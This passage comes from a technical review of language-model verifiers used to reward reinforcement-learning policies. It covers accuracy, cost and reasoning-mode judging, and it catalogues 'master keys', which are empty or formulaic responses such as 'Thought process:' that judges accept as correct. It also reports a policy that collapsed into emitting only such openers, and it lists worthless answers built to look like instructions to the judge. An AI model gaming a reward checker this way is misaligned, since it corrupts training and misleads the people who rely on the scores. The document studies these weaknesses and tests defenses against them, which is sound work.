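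Yan and colleagues report that the verifier by Su and colleagues scored 72.2% on the hard set, while Liu and colleagues report 82.4% and Zhao and colleagues 82.5%. The prompt doesn't resolve the conflict, since Yan and colleagues say they used each trained verifier's own template, as Liu and colleagues did. The lower figure is probably a mistake, because the scores Yan and colleagues give for the four answer types average 66.6%, not 72.2%, when weighted by the number of responses. The same calculation for xVerify and CompassVerifier-32B matches their published totals. At about 82%, the verifier would be level with xVerify-8B on the hard set and ahead of it on the ordinary set.

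### Cost and speed per verdict

Chen and colleagues paid $13.09 for GPT-4o's direct verdicts on the 6,122 items of the VAR test set, or about 0.2 cents each. Letting GPT-4o reason first raised the total to $20.15. At those prices, the 5.3 million verdicts in the R1-Zero training run would have cost about $11,400 without reasoning and $17,500 with it. The price would be higher for a policy that writes very long responses, because the judge has to read them.

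A trained verifier can run on the developer's own hardware. In timing tests with 200 responses of each question type, xVerify-0.5B averaged 40 seconds per 200 verdicts on one GPU. xVerify-32B, which is 64 times as large, took 91 seconds on two GPUs, or between four and five times as much GPU time. The 1-billion-parameter version was slightly faster than the 0.5-billion one, so fixed overheads probably account for much of the time. The judge models in the test that Chen and colleagues did not train took between 131 and 2,847 seconds.

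At the measured speed, xVerify-0.5B would take less than two minutes on a single GPU to produce the 512 verdicts in one R1-Zero step, and using more GPUs can shorten this. A judge on a remote server adds network delays and usage limits.

Small models that output only a verdict have the speed advantage. General-Verifier, though trained as a verifier, loses some of this advantage because it writes out its reasoning. An open general-purpose model such as Qwen3-4B also runs locally, and the developer does not have to train it. Qwen3-4B did slightly better than CompassVerifier-7B on the ordinary VerifyBench but 13.5 points worse on the hard set.

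### Newer models

The general-purpose judges in these tables date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do better. *AutoVerifier* reports 90.3% for GPT-5.4-Mini on VerifyBench-Hard, which is higher than the score for gpt-oss-120b and the published scores for CompassVerifier-32B. The 91.90% for CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B is not strictly comparable, but it suggests that small trained verifiers still match at least the smaller commercial models on disputed items.

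In most of these comparisons, the trained verifiers and the general-purpose judges also differ in whether they reason before giving a verdict. gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-14B, among the strongest general-purpose judges in the tables, can work through a problem first, while xVerify and CompassVerifier were tested without that step. This could explain part of xVerify's low recall in mathematics, where recognising an equivalent answer may take several lines of algebra.

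## Verifiers that reason before judging compared with verifiers that answer at once

A direct-judgment verifier outputs only a verdict v, which it chooses from the probabilities P(v | q, a, y), where q, a and y are the question, reference answer and response as before. A reasoning-mode verifier first writes an analysis z and then chooses v from P(v | q, a, y, z). Two runs of a reasoning-mode verifier on the same response can produce different analyses and therefore different verdicts.

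Only text that comes before the verdict can affect it. The Omni-Judge template, which Zhao and colleagues reprint, requires the judge to copy out the response's final answer, state TRUE or FALSE, and only then justify the decision.

### Asking for reasoning and training for it

A developer can get an analysis in three ways, and a result for one of them need not hold for the others.

- **A prompt that asks for reasoning.** An ordinary model such as GPT-4o writes an analysis if the prompt tells it to think step by step.
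- **A model trained to reason.** DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 work through a problem before answering even if the prompt doesn't mention reasoning. Even with a prompt that allows only YES or NO, o1 reasons before it produces that one word.
- **A verifier trained to reason about equivalence.** General-Verifier and SCI-Verifier learned from worked comparisons between a response and a reference answer.

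### Arguments for and against

Deciding whether two answers are equivalent can take several steps. If the reference is 25 m/s and the response is 90 km/h, the verifier has to convert one of them. If the reference is sin 2x and the response is 2 sin x cos x, it has to apply a trigonometric identity. An answer with four parts requires four comparisons. A direct-judgment verifier must do all of this while computing a single token, whereas a reasoning-mode verifier can write down an intermediate result and use it in the next step.

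The main argument against is cost, which, as Yan and colleagues warn, can rival that of writing the responses.

The other argument is that a verifier may use the extra text to solve the question instead of comparing answers. Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude 4 Sonnet sometimes ignored the instruction to compare two answers, solved the question itself, and compared the reference answer with its own solution. A verifier that does this may overrule a correct reference if its own solution is wrong. If its solution is right and agrees with the reference, it may accept a response that contains no answer. General-Verifier's template includes the instruction "Do not solve the question by yourself" to prevent this, but it opens with an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, which is commonly used for solving problems.

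### Adding a reasoning prompt to GPT-4o

Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4o on the VAR dataset with and without a request to reason first.

| Answer type | Test set, direct (%) | Test set, reasoning (%) | Generalization set, direct (%) | Generalization set, reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 96.75 | 97.23 | 95.38 | 94.88 |
| Mathematics | 95.80 | 95.88 | 94.76 | 94.71 |
| Short answer | 96.20 | 96.63 | 97.49 | 97.42 |
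| Classification | 97.43 | 99.38 | 97.98 | 97.52 |
| All | 96.39 | 96.95 | 96.18 | 95.92 |

Reasoning produced a net 34 more correct verdicts out of 6,122 on the test set and about 17 fewer out of 6,468 on the generalization set. On the test set it cost about $7 more, or about 21 cents for each additional correct verdict. Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is a better way to improve a judge than prompting it to reason.

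More than half of the improvement came from classification, where the verifier only has to match a label such as "positive". In mathematics, where written working should help most, the net change on the test set was about two verdicts in 2,331.

However, VAR is a weak test of reasoning because GPT-4o already judged about 96% of the responses correctly without it. *SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models of several sizes with and without reasoning on VerifierBench and VerifyBench-Hard, which contain only responses that were hard for other judges. It reports that reasoning consistently raised accuracy. The two findings are compatible if reasoning mainly helps with responses that models often misjudge when they answer at once.

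### Models trained to reason

DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 make a useful pair because DeepSeek built both from the same base model and trained only R1 extensively to reason. On the ordinary VerifyBench, Yan and colleagues found almost no difference, with R1 at 95.15% and V3 at 94.75%. Their scores on VerifyBench-Hard, 86.6% for R1 and 79.7% for V3, convert into these counts:

| Answer type | Responses | V3 correct | R1 correct | Difference |
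|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 252 | 205 | 207 | +2 |
| Expressions | 88 | 68 | 72 | +4 |
| Multiple choice | 430 | 351 | 391 | +40 |
| Text | 230 | 173 | 196 | +23 |
| All | 1,000 | 797 | 866 | +69 |

Multiple choice and text account for 63 of the 69 additional correct verdicts, which algebra can't explain. Reasoning may help R1 find which option a long response ends with, or check a list word by word, as in the sorting question where the response left out "cortex" and "foot". Accuracy on expressions rose 4.5 points, but that is only four of 88 verdicts. On the ordinary set, R1 was slightly less accurate than V3 on expressions, at 92.6% against 93.0%.

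OpenAI's models show a similar gain, though of a different kind. On the hard set, o1 rejected 52 fewer correct responses than GPT-4o but accepted seven more wrong ones, by the error counts worked out earlier from the tests by Zhao and colleagues. Its whole advantage came from accepting correct answers that GPT-4o had rejected, as the argument for reasoning predicts. The two models differ in more than reasoning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

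#### Short and long outputs

Li and colleagues limited output to 8 tokens in some of their tests, and none of the models that reason first gave a valid verdict within that limit. A developer who switches to a reasoning model but keeps a short output limit would therefore get no usable rewards.

Some of the judges in these tests were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen2.5 models on R1's written reasoning. Comparing them with Qwen2.5-Instruct models of the same size gives a rough idea of how training to solve problems affects a verifier. The accuracies below are for whole responses and the longer limit of about 4,000 tokens.

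| Judge | Mode | Mathematics (%) | Chemistry (%) | Biology (%) | Physics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | direct | 78.08 | 90.15 | 62.25 | 91.67 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | reasoning | 76.18 | 81.06 | 68.67 | 95.69 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | direct | 81.08 | 85.28 | 62.25 | 95.39 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | reasoning | 72.37 | 79.10 | 72.29 | 96.59 |
| Qwen3-14B | reasoning | 85.39 | 92.61 | 84.34 | 96.99 |
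| Qwen3-32B | reasoning | 74.67 | 83.82 | 83.40 | 95.89 |

In these tests, the ability to reason did not make a model a reliable verifier. The distilled models were worse than their direct counterparts in mathematics and chemistry and better in biology and physics. Qwen3-14B had the best accuracy in every subject in the table, but Qwen3-32B, which reasons in the same way and is more than twice as large, scored almost 11 points lower in mathematics. The 4,000-token limit may have contributed by cutting off some analyses before the verdict.

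Li and colleagues also tested R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, a small verifier trained to reason. It accepted 93.98% of the correct responses when it received only the content of the final box, and 86.36% when it received the whole response. For a small model, finding the answer in a long text may be as difficult as judging equivalence, and an extraction program can help find it with very little compute.

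### Reasoning under master keys

Master keys are responses with no content, such as a colon or "Thought process:", that some verifiers accept as correct. A verifier that writes out its analysis should detect that there is no answer to compare. Zhao and colleagues tested this with ten master keys on five question sets. To test verifiers with reasoning, they asked for step-by-step analysis, sampled five outputs at a temperature of 0.2 (a setting that allows a little randomness) and took the majority verdict. For direct judgments, they took one verdict at a temperature of 0.

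Each cell gives the average false positive rate in the direct condition, then in the reasoning condition. GSM8K contains grade-school arithmetic, MATH is harder, and AIME is harder still. The other two sets cover general subjects. The AIME and overall averages for the Llama judges with reasoning come from the published rates for the individual keys.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-72B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama 3 70B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) |
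|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4 → 5.3 | 9.0 → 34.6 | 66.2 → 43.4 | 55.0 → 30.8 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 → 34.5 | 15.2 → 23.9 | 76.6 → 66.8 | 83.0 → 48.4 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 → 95.5 | 12.8 → 87.6 | 83.4 → 96.7 | 79.1 → 77.9 |
| MATH | 78.7 → 81.0 | 22.1 → 51.6 | 87.7 → 82.8 | 85.6 → 42.5 |
| AIME | 54.0 → 38.1 | 3.9 → 4.2 | 89.1 → 57.4 | 82.0 → 7.9 |
| Average | 66.8 → 50.9 | 12.6 → 40.4 | 80.6 → 69.4 | 76.9 → 41.5 |

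Reasoning lowered the average rate at which three of the four judges accepted empty responses. For Qwen2.5-7B, which had been by far the safest without reasoning, the rate more than tripled. None of the four became safe enough to use without another check, since even the best of them still accepted 40.4% of empty responses on average. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the effect of reasoning depends on the model and the subject.

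With reasoning, all four judges accepted empty responses most often on GSM8K, less often on MATH and least often on AIME, a pattern not visible in the averages. Without reasoning, only Qwen2.5-72B showed that order. The order matches how easy the questions are for a model to solve, which suggests that the judges were solving them. On GSM8K, a judge will usually reach the reference answer itself, find that the two answers match and reply YES. On AIME, Llama 3 8B will seldom reach the reference answer, so it finds a mismatch and replies NO.

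Zhao and colleagues proposed this explanation for the high rates of large judges that give direct verdicts. They also found that removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero. They did not combine that change with the reasoning prompt, which would test whether the same thing happens when the judge reasons first.

Over all five sets, o1, which was trained to reason, accepted 6.0% of the empty responses, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o. But on GSM8K the two were close, at 17.6% for o1 and 21.5% for GPT-4o, and o1 accepted "Thought process:" more often, at 34.0% compared with 21.1%. Among verifiers trained for the task, General-Verifier, which reasons, accepted 9.7% on average, while the direct-judgment verifier by Su and colleagues accepted 1.1%. ByteDance's Seed team had trained a reasoning version of its verifier because the direct version left loopholes.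 These results don't contradict that experience, but they show that reasoning can create loopholes too.

#### What the majority vote adds

Zhao and colleagues changed the reasoning, the number of outputs and the temperature together, so the table doesn't measure reasoning alone. Suppose that a verifier accepts a particular response with probability p each time it runs, independently of other runs. A vote of five accepts the response with probability

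10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

If each of five independent runs accepts a response with probability p, the majority accepts it with probability 0.16 when p is 0.3 and 0.84 when p is 0.7. Voting therefore makes a verifier more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. If the verifier accepts an empty response in most runs, voting makes that mistake more frequent. This could explain part of the increase on GSM8K, although at a temperature of 0.2 the five outputs are probably similar and voting may change little.

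Evidence from a related task suggests that repeated runs mostly repeat the same mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of attempts by AI agents at computer terminal tasks, without a reference answer. Averaging 16 evaluations raised the share of pairs in which the successful attempt scored higher from 74.7% to 77.4%. If each evaluation had an independent 25% chance of error, a majority vote of 16 would be right more than 95% of the time. The actual gain was under three percentage points for 16 times the computation, which indicates that most errors came from something the evaluations had in common.

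### Verifiers trained to reason about equivalence

Zheng and colleagues argue that a verifier should reason, but briefly. Their SCI-Verifier comes in versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and they trained it in two stages.

In the first stage, large models wrote many analyses of verification examples, and Zheng and colleagues kept only the concise, well-structured ones. If an analysis came from a reasoning model, they discarded the long reasoning and kept only the final summary. They then fine-tuned the small model on these texts.

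The second stage is reinforcement learning, so the verifier itself becomes the model being trained. Its reward is R = R_align + P, where R_align is the reward for the judgment and P is a penalty on an output of n tokens:

- P = 0 if n ≤ L_max
- P = −λ(n − L_max) / L_buffer if L_max < n ≤ L_max + L_buffer
- P = −∞ if n is larger.

L_max is the length allowed without penalty, L_buffer is the width of a tolerance zone and λ sets the size of the penalty. For example, with an invented limit of 400 tokens and a buffer of 200, the reward for a 500-token analysis would drop by λ/2. The infinite penalty in the last line can't be literal, because the algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group, and one infinite value would make every advantage in the group undefined. The training code presumably uses a large finite number or cuts the output off.

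#### Training data and benchmark

Zheng and colleagues also built SCI-VerifyBench, a set of 2,500 items with 500 each from mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general scientific questions. In each subject, 350 items are responses written by language models and 150 are synthetic, made by rewriting an answer in an equivalent form. Five language models judged the candidates, and people labelled those on which the models disagreed. The 14,000 training examples came from the same process, but language models labelled most of them.

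All the general-purpose models in the table could reason before judging, and the trained verifiers used their default prompts. CompassVerifier wrote about 200 tokens per verdict with its default prompt, so it is not a direct-judgment verifier here.

| Verifier | Mathematics (%) | Physics (%) | Chemistry (%) | Biology (%) | General (%) | All (%) | Tokens per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
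| xVerify-8B | 72.8 | 55.6 | 80.8 | 83.6 | 83.0 | 75.16 | 1 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 77.4 | 67.6 | 81.6 | 80.6 | 82.8 | 78.00 | 212 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 61.6 | 79.2 | 81.8 | 75.0 | 74.52 | 1,033 |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.4 | 61.0 | 81.8 | 85.2 | 73.8 | 75.64 | 4,601 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.8 | 67.8 | 84.2 | 86.0 | 89.0 | 81.16 | 110 |
| GPT-5 | 82.6 | 74.6 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 90.4 | 84.92 | 385 |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 87.6 | 79.6 | 80.6 | 94.4 | 89.2 | 86.28 | 491 |

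Longer reasoning did not always lead to more accurate verdicts. Qwen3-8B wrote about a thousand tokens per verdict and scored slightly lower than xVerify-8B, which wrote one token. Qwen3-235B wrote the most and was less accurate than gpt-oss-120b, which wrote the least of the models that reasoned. SCI-Verifier-8B wrote less than half as much as Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size, and was almost 12 points more accurate.

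Reasoning and suitable training together give SCI-Verifier-8B its largest leads over xVerify-8B in physics (24 points) and mathematics (15 points), where answers contain units and formulas. It leads by 6 points on general questions, and the two are level in chemistry.

SCI-Verifier has the same advantage that CompassVerifier has on VerifierBench, though, because its training data came from the same pipeline as the test. Zheng and colleagues also preferred test items on which human experts and language models disagreed, which again puts general-purpose judges at a disadvantage. Their claim that the 8-billion-parameter version matches GPT-5 therefore applies only to this benchmark.

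#### The cost in tokens

The responses in SCI-VerifyBench average 2,980 tokens. Qwen3-235B wrote about 1.5 times that many to judge each response, so the warning by Yan and colleagues about compute is if anything too mild for such a judge. SCI-Verifier-8B wrote about a sixth of the response's length. The 512 verdicts in one R1-Zero training step would take about 250,000 tokens from SCI-Verifier-8B, 2.4 million from Qwen3-235B and 512 from xVerify-8B. These counts leave out the compute needed to read the response, which every verifier has to do, and the compute per token, which rises with the size of the model.

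#### Calculating with a program

Some useful reasoning steps are calculations, which a program can do more reliably than a language model. *CoSineVerifier* (2025) describes a 4-billion-parameter verifier that can run Python code while it judges. According to the paper, it outperforms much larger models on difficult verification benchmarks, and running code helps with algebraic equivalence and physical constants.

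A 2 kg object weighs 19.6 N if g is 9.8 m/s² and 20 N if g is 10 m/s². Code can recalculate the response's answer with the reference's value of g and confirm that it matches the reference answer, but the model has to judge from the question's wording whether g = 10 was allowed. The model has less to judge when the answers are formulas, because a program can evaluate both expressions at several values of x, and one clear difference proves that they are not equivalent.

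### Which answers justify the extra cost

A verifier that answers at once is enough for multiple-choice answers. xVerify-8B, using one token per verdict, judged more of the multiple-choice responses in VerifyBench-Hard correctly than DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b did. Plain numbers don't seem to need reasoning either, since R1 judged only two more of 252 numeric answers correctly than DeepSeek-V3 did. Names and other short factual answers also don't seem to need it, since reasoning hardly changed GPT-4o's accuracy on them in VAR.

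Reasoning before judging is most clearly justified when checking an answer requires algebra, a unit conversion or a physical constant. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, xVerify-8B rejected more than twice as many correct mathematics responses as Qwen3-14B. Reasoning may also be justified for longer text answers and lists if the verifier has to check every element, but the evidence for this is mainly R1's 23 additional verdicts on VerifyBench-Hard.

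Sending only xVerify-8B's rejections to Qwen3-14B would save little on those mathematics responses, because xVerify-8B rejects about 773 of the 999. It would save more as the policy improves and more of its responses pass the first check. Sorting the questions by answer type before training is simpler, since the reference answer usually shows whether a response will contain a letter, a number or a formula.

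Reasoning-mode verifiers are a poor choice for easy questions, even when the answers are mathematical. A direct verifier or a program can judge most grade-school answers, and on the grade-school benchmark GSM8K, reasoning led three of the four judges to accept more empty responses.

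## Empty and formulaic responses that verifiers accept

Zhao and colleagues found this weakness by accident when one of their training runs failed. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens as the KL divergence, a measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting model, rose sharply.

After the run, the team gave the policy 5,000 other questions from the same dataset. It answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:", 3.00% with only "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and 1.98% with one of eleven similar openers. The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct.

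The collapse happened in a run of only 120,000 verdicts, from four responses to each of 30,000 questions. The R1-Zero run had about 5.3 million verdicts.

### Why the policy stopped answering

A policy that tries to answer and solves a share p of the questions earns an average reward of FPR + J × p, which is at most 1 − FNR. In tests by the same team, Qwen2.5-72B was 94.3% accurate on VerifyBench. If its mistakes there were evenly split between false positives and false negatives, both error rates are 5.7% and J is 0.886, so a policy has to solve about 95% of the questions to average 0.9. Responding with "Thought Process:" earned about 0.9 without solving any. The judge's error rates on the training questions may have been different, but a 7-billion-parameter policy probably solved far fewer than 95% of them.

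Language models often begin a solution with a phrase like this, so the policy only had to stop after it.

### Ten master keys and twelve judges

Zhao and colleagues then tested how common the weakness was. They wrote ten master keys, four of them symbols (a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon) and six of them openers ("Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish). They submitted each key as the response to 18,252 questions from five datasets. None of the keys contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive and the test needed no human labels.

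The table gives each judge's false positive rate, averaged over the keys and the five datasets, and its highest rate for any single key on any single dataset. Two of the judges are Master-RM models, which the team trained to reject empty and formulaic responses.

| Judge | Average (%) | Highest (%) | Where the highest occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 | Blank space, AIME |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9 | 92.0 | Blank space, AIME |
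| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 | "Thought process:", GSM8K; "Solution", AIME |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3 | 54.1 | "Thought process:", Multi-subject RLVR |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 | "Solution", MATH |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 | Blank space, MATH |
| General-Verifier | 9.7 | 87.0 | "Thought process:", AIME |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
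| Verifier by Su and colleagues | 1.1 | 11.5 | Blank space, NaturalReasoning |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8 | 5.4 | "Respuesta", NaturalReasoning |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1 | 2.9 | Colon, NaturalReasoning |

For training, a verifier's highest acceptance rate for these responses matters more than its average, because a policy can exploit a single phrase that works. General-Verifier has a lower average than GPT-4o, but on AIME it accepted "Thought process:" for 87% of the questions. A policy trained against it on competition problems could have collapsed in the same way.

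Different keys work on different judges. The next table gives the published rates for seven of the ten keys, averaged over the five datasets.

| Response | Qwen2.5-72B (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Claude 4 Sonnet (%) | o1 (%) | General-Verifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank space | 56.8 | 20.7 | 26.5 | 5.3 | 45.2 |
| Comma | 61.6 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Colon | 68.5 | 10.4 | 24.6 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
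| "Thought process:" | 79.3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 12.1 | 44.8 |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 78.2 | 34.8 | 22.8 | 13.8 | 1.9 |
| "Solution" | 82.4 | 29.8 | 16.1 | 10.2 | 0.3 |
| "Solution" in Japanese | 41.0 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Qwen2.5-72B often accepts every one of these responses. General-Verifier accepts a blank space or "Thought process:" almost half the time but, with few exceptions, rarely accepts the others. A developer who tested it only with a comma and "Solution" would wrongly conclude that it reliably rejects such responses.

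The ten phrases are only a sample of those that verifiers accept. When Zhao and colleagues tried six reworded versions of the English openers on GPT-4o, it accepted them for between 5.4% (AIME) and 26.3% (GSM8K) of the questions in each dataset. Gupta and Joshi report that later automated searches have found many more short triggers.

### Model size and the risk of solving the question

Larger judges do not reliably have lower false positive rates. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Instruct models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on all ten keys. The smallest model had the lowest false positive rate, but it was useless as a judge because its agreement with GPT-4o on 2,500 ordinary responses, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.10. The false positive rate rose steeply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Kappa was 0.85 for the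 7-billion model and 0.92 for the 14-billion one, so the team recommends judges of about that size.

They offer a tentative explanation for each stage of the curve:

- The 0.5-billion model compares strings and replies NO to anything that looks different from the reference.
- The models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters notice rough similarity in meaning but cannot check details, so they reply YES too often.
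- The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters can compare the answers precisely and are still cautious.
- The largest models tend to solve the question themselves instead of comparing the two answers.

The recommendation to use mid-sized judges depends on one model family. Llama-3-8B, which is about the same size as Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 76.9% of the empty responses, almost as many as Llama-3-70B.

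The idea that large judges solve the question themselves has better support. GPT-4o accepted fewer empty responses on harder questions (21.5% on GSM8K, 17.5% on MATH and 3.6% on AIME), and o1 showed the same order. But Claude 4 Sonnet, the model in which the team had noticed the behaviour, showed the reverse, accepting 4.7% on GSM8K and 28.2% on AIME. Llama-3-70B also accepted slightly more on AIME than on GSM8K, although it would solve far fewer of the AIME questions, so self-solving can't be the whole explanation for these two models. Claude may work through a question only when it looks hard, but nobody tested this.

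#### Taking the question out of the prompt

A judge that doesn't receive the question can't solve it. Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt and left only the response and the reference answer. These are the average false positive rates over the ten keys:

| Questions | Qwen2.5-72B, with question (%) | Qwen2.5-72B, without (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, with question (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, without (%) |
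|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 50.1 | 15.2 | 2.3 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 0.7 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 2.8 | 22.1 | 6.1 |
| AIME | 54.0 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |

The change removes most of the problem in mathematics. On NaturalReasoning, which has open-domain questions, Qwen2.5-72B still accepted half of the empty responses, so there must have been another cause. The team did not identify it.

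They recommend leaving the question out of the judge's prompt for mathematics and keeping it for general subjects, where a judge often needs it to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Even in mathematics, a judge needs the question for some answers, such as rounded decimals. The team tested the shorter prompt only on empty responses, so it is unknown how much leaving out the question hurts accuracy on those answers. Prompting a judge to reason first is a less dependable remedy, since it made Qwen2.5-7B much worse.

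### Training a verifier to reject openers

Zhao and colleagues also tried to remove the weakness by training. Their method has five steps.

1. They took the 160,000 training examples that Su and colleagues had released. Each has a question, a reference answer, a response written by Qwen2.5-7B and a YES or NO verdict from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.
2. They drew 20,000 questions from this set at random and had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each.
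3. They kept only the first sentence of every solution, for example one announcing that the task is to find the mode, median and average of some donations. Such a sentence almost never contains an answer.
4. They labelled all 20,000 sentences NO and checked that none of them was one of the ten master keys.
5. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for one pass over the combined 180,000 examples.

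The training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss,

L = −Σ log P(v | q, a, y),

where v is the labelled verdict, q the question, a the reference answer and y the response. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the labelled verdict. One example in nine now teaches the model that an introduction is not an answer.

Both Master-RM models accepted none of the keys on GSM8K, MATH or AIME. Their training examples contained no bare punctuation, so the models had learned something more general than a list of phrases to refuse.

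The extra examples deserve only part of the credit. The verifier by Su and colleagues has the same base model as Master-RM-7B and learned from the original 160,000 examples alone, and its average rate was already 1.1%. The addition helped most on NaturalReasoning, where the average fell from 5.2% to 0.7% and the rate for "Thought process:" fell from 10.9% to 2.0%. (The earlier result is odd, because Qwen2.5-72B had supplied the verdicts for those examples, and it accepts two thirds of empty responses. Presumably the 160,000 responses were nearly all real attempts, on which it is a good teacher.)

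The VerifyBench scores suggest that adding 20,000 negative examples didn't make Master-RM-7B too strict. Its accuracy was 94.45% on the main set and 84.4% on VerifyBench-Hard, compared with 95.00% and 82.5% for the verifier by Su and colleagues. The accuracy and macro F1 scores on the hard set imply that Master-RM-7B rejected 81 of the 291 correct responses and accepted 75 wrong ones, while the other verifier rejected 96 and accepted 79. Master-RM-32B was more accurate on the hard set, at 86.8%, but it rejected 116 correct responses, or 40%. Its base model rejected 131.

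All of these tests used fixed responses, whereas a policy in training keeps trying new ones for as long as any of them earn a reward. Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the failed training run with Master-RM as the judge, and Gupta and Joshi also list the method as tested only offline. Zhao and colleagues note that they did not test phrases from the end of a solution, such as those that announce a check of the result.

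### Precision and recall of three programs

A rule-based checker that compares numbers will never accept "Thought process:" as an answer, but using one has drawbacks. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured these in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (first titled *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*). They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets and collected 8,000 responses in total from weaker models and long-reasoning ones, which GPT-4o then labelled. In a check of 1,000 examples, which also included general science, GPT-4o's labels agreed with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa 0.93).

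Three answer-checking programs were tested on the responses of the strongest model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The programs were the simple string matcher from the training framework verl, Alibaba's Qwen-Math checker, and Hugging Face's Math-Verify. Precision was 0.98 or higher in every case. The table gives recall.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
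|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The last column covers general science, where the programs rejected about half or more of the correct responses. In one mathematics example, the problem is to find the number of points where the diagonals of an n-sided polygon intersect inside it. The reference answer is "n choose 4", and the program rejected the equivalent expression n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24.

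Recall also fell when stronger models wrote the responses, because they solve more of the questions with complicated answers. A program's false negatives therefore become more frequent as training improves the model.

*HardVerify-Math Bench*, which comes with *TinyV* (2025), contains 250 questions whose answers are hard to verify. The developers picked 115 by hand from an olympiad benchmark and 10 from MATH because their complex formats tend to cause false negatives. The other 125 come from Big-Math. Llama-3.1-8B solves these less than 5% of the time, and experts judged their answers hard to check. The benchmark is useful for finding verifiers that are too strict, but it can't show whether a verifier accepts empty responses, because the developers chose questions whose correct answers checkers tend to reject.

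### Thirteen kinds of worthless answer

To recover the lost recall, Huang and colleagues passed everything that the program rejected to a language model. To test how easily such models could be fooled, they then submitted 13 worthless answers, each of a different kind, for each of 471 mathematics problems. Some had no content, such as a single bracket or a 1,000-character random string. Others were words like "Yes", vaguely justified claims that the answer was correct, or text made to look like an instruction to the judge or a verdict the judge had already reached.

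| Verifier | Single symbols (%) | Random text (%) | Claim with a vague justification (%) | Average of 13 kinds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.4 | 5.5 | 77.9 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9 | 5.1 | 37.8 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 23.6 | 20.8 | 25.5 | 12.3 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 29.5 | 10.6 | 27.6 | 18.8 |
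| General-Verifier | 5.9 | 18.1 | 28.5 | 7.7 |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, had the highest rate, 77.9%. The mathematics models wrongly accepted empty and formulaic responses more often than general models of the same size, even at 72 billion parameters.

Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of these answers, but 66.8% of the master keys. The prompts probably explain most of the gap. Huang and colleagues normally gave models without verification training the reference and the extracted answer but not the question, and told them to reject nonsense such as a random string. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question, they measured rates of 0.0% to 2.8% for the same model on mathematics. The two studies therefore agree, and both rates depend on the prompt as well as the model.

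#### Why xVerify resists

The xVerify models, which output only a verdict, accepted almost none of these responses. Huang and colleagues call these models discriminative, unlike generative verifiers, which write text before they decide. They offer two reasons for the difference. A misleading phrase can steer a written analysis in the wrong direction, and discriminative verifiers don't write one. Training on only two outputs may also teach a model to ignore features that don't separate right from wrong answers, such as style.

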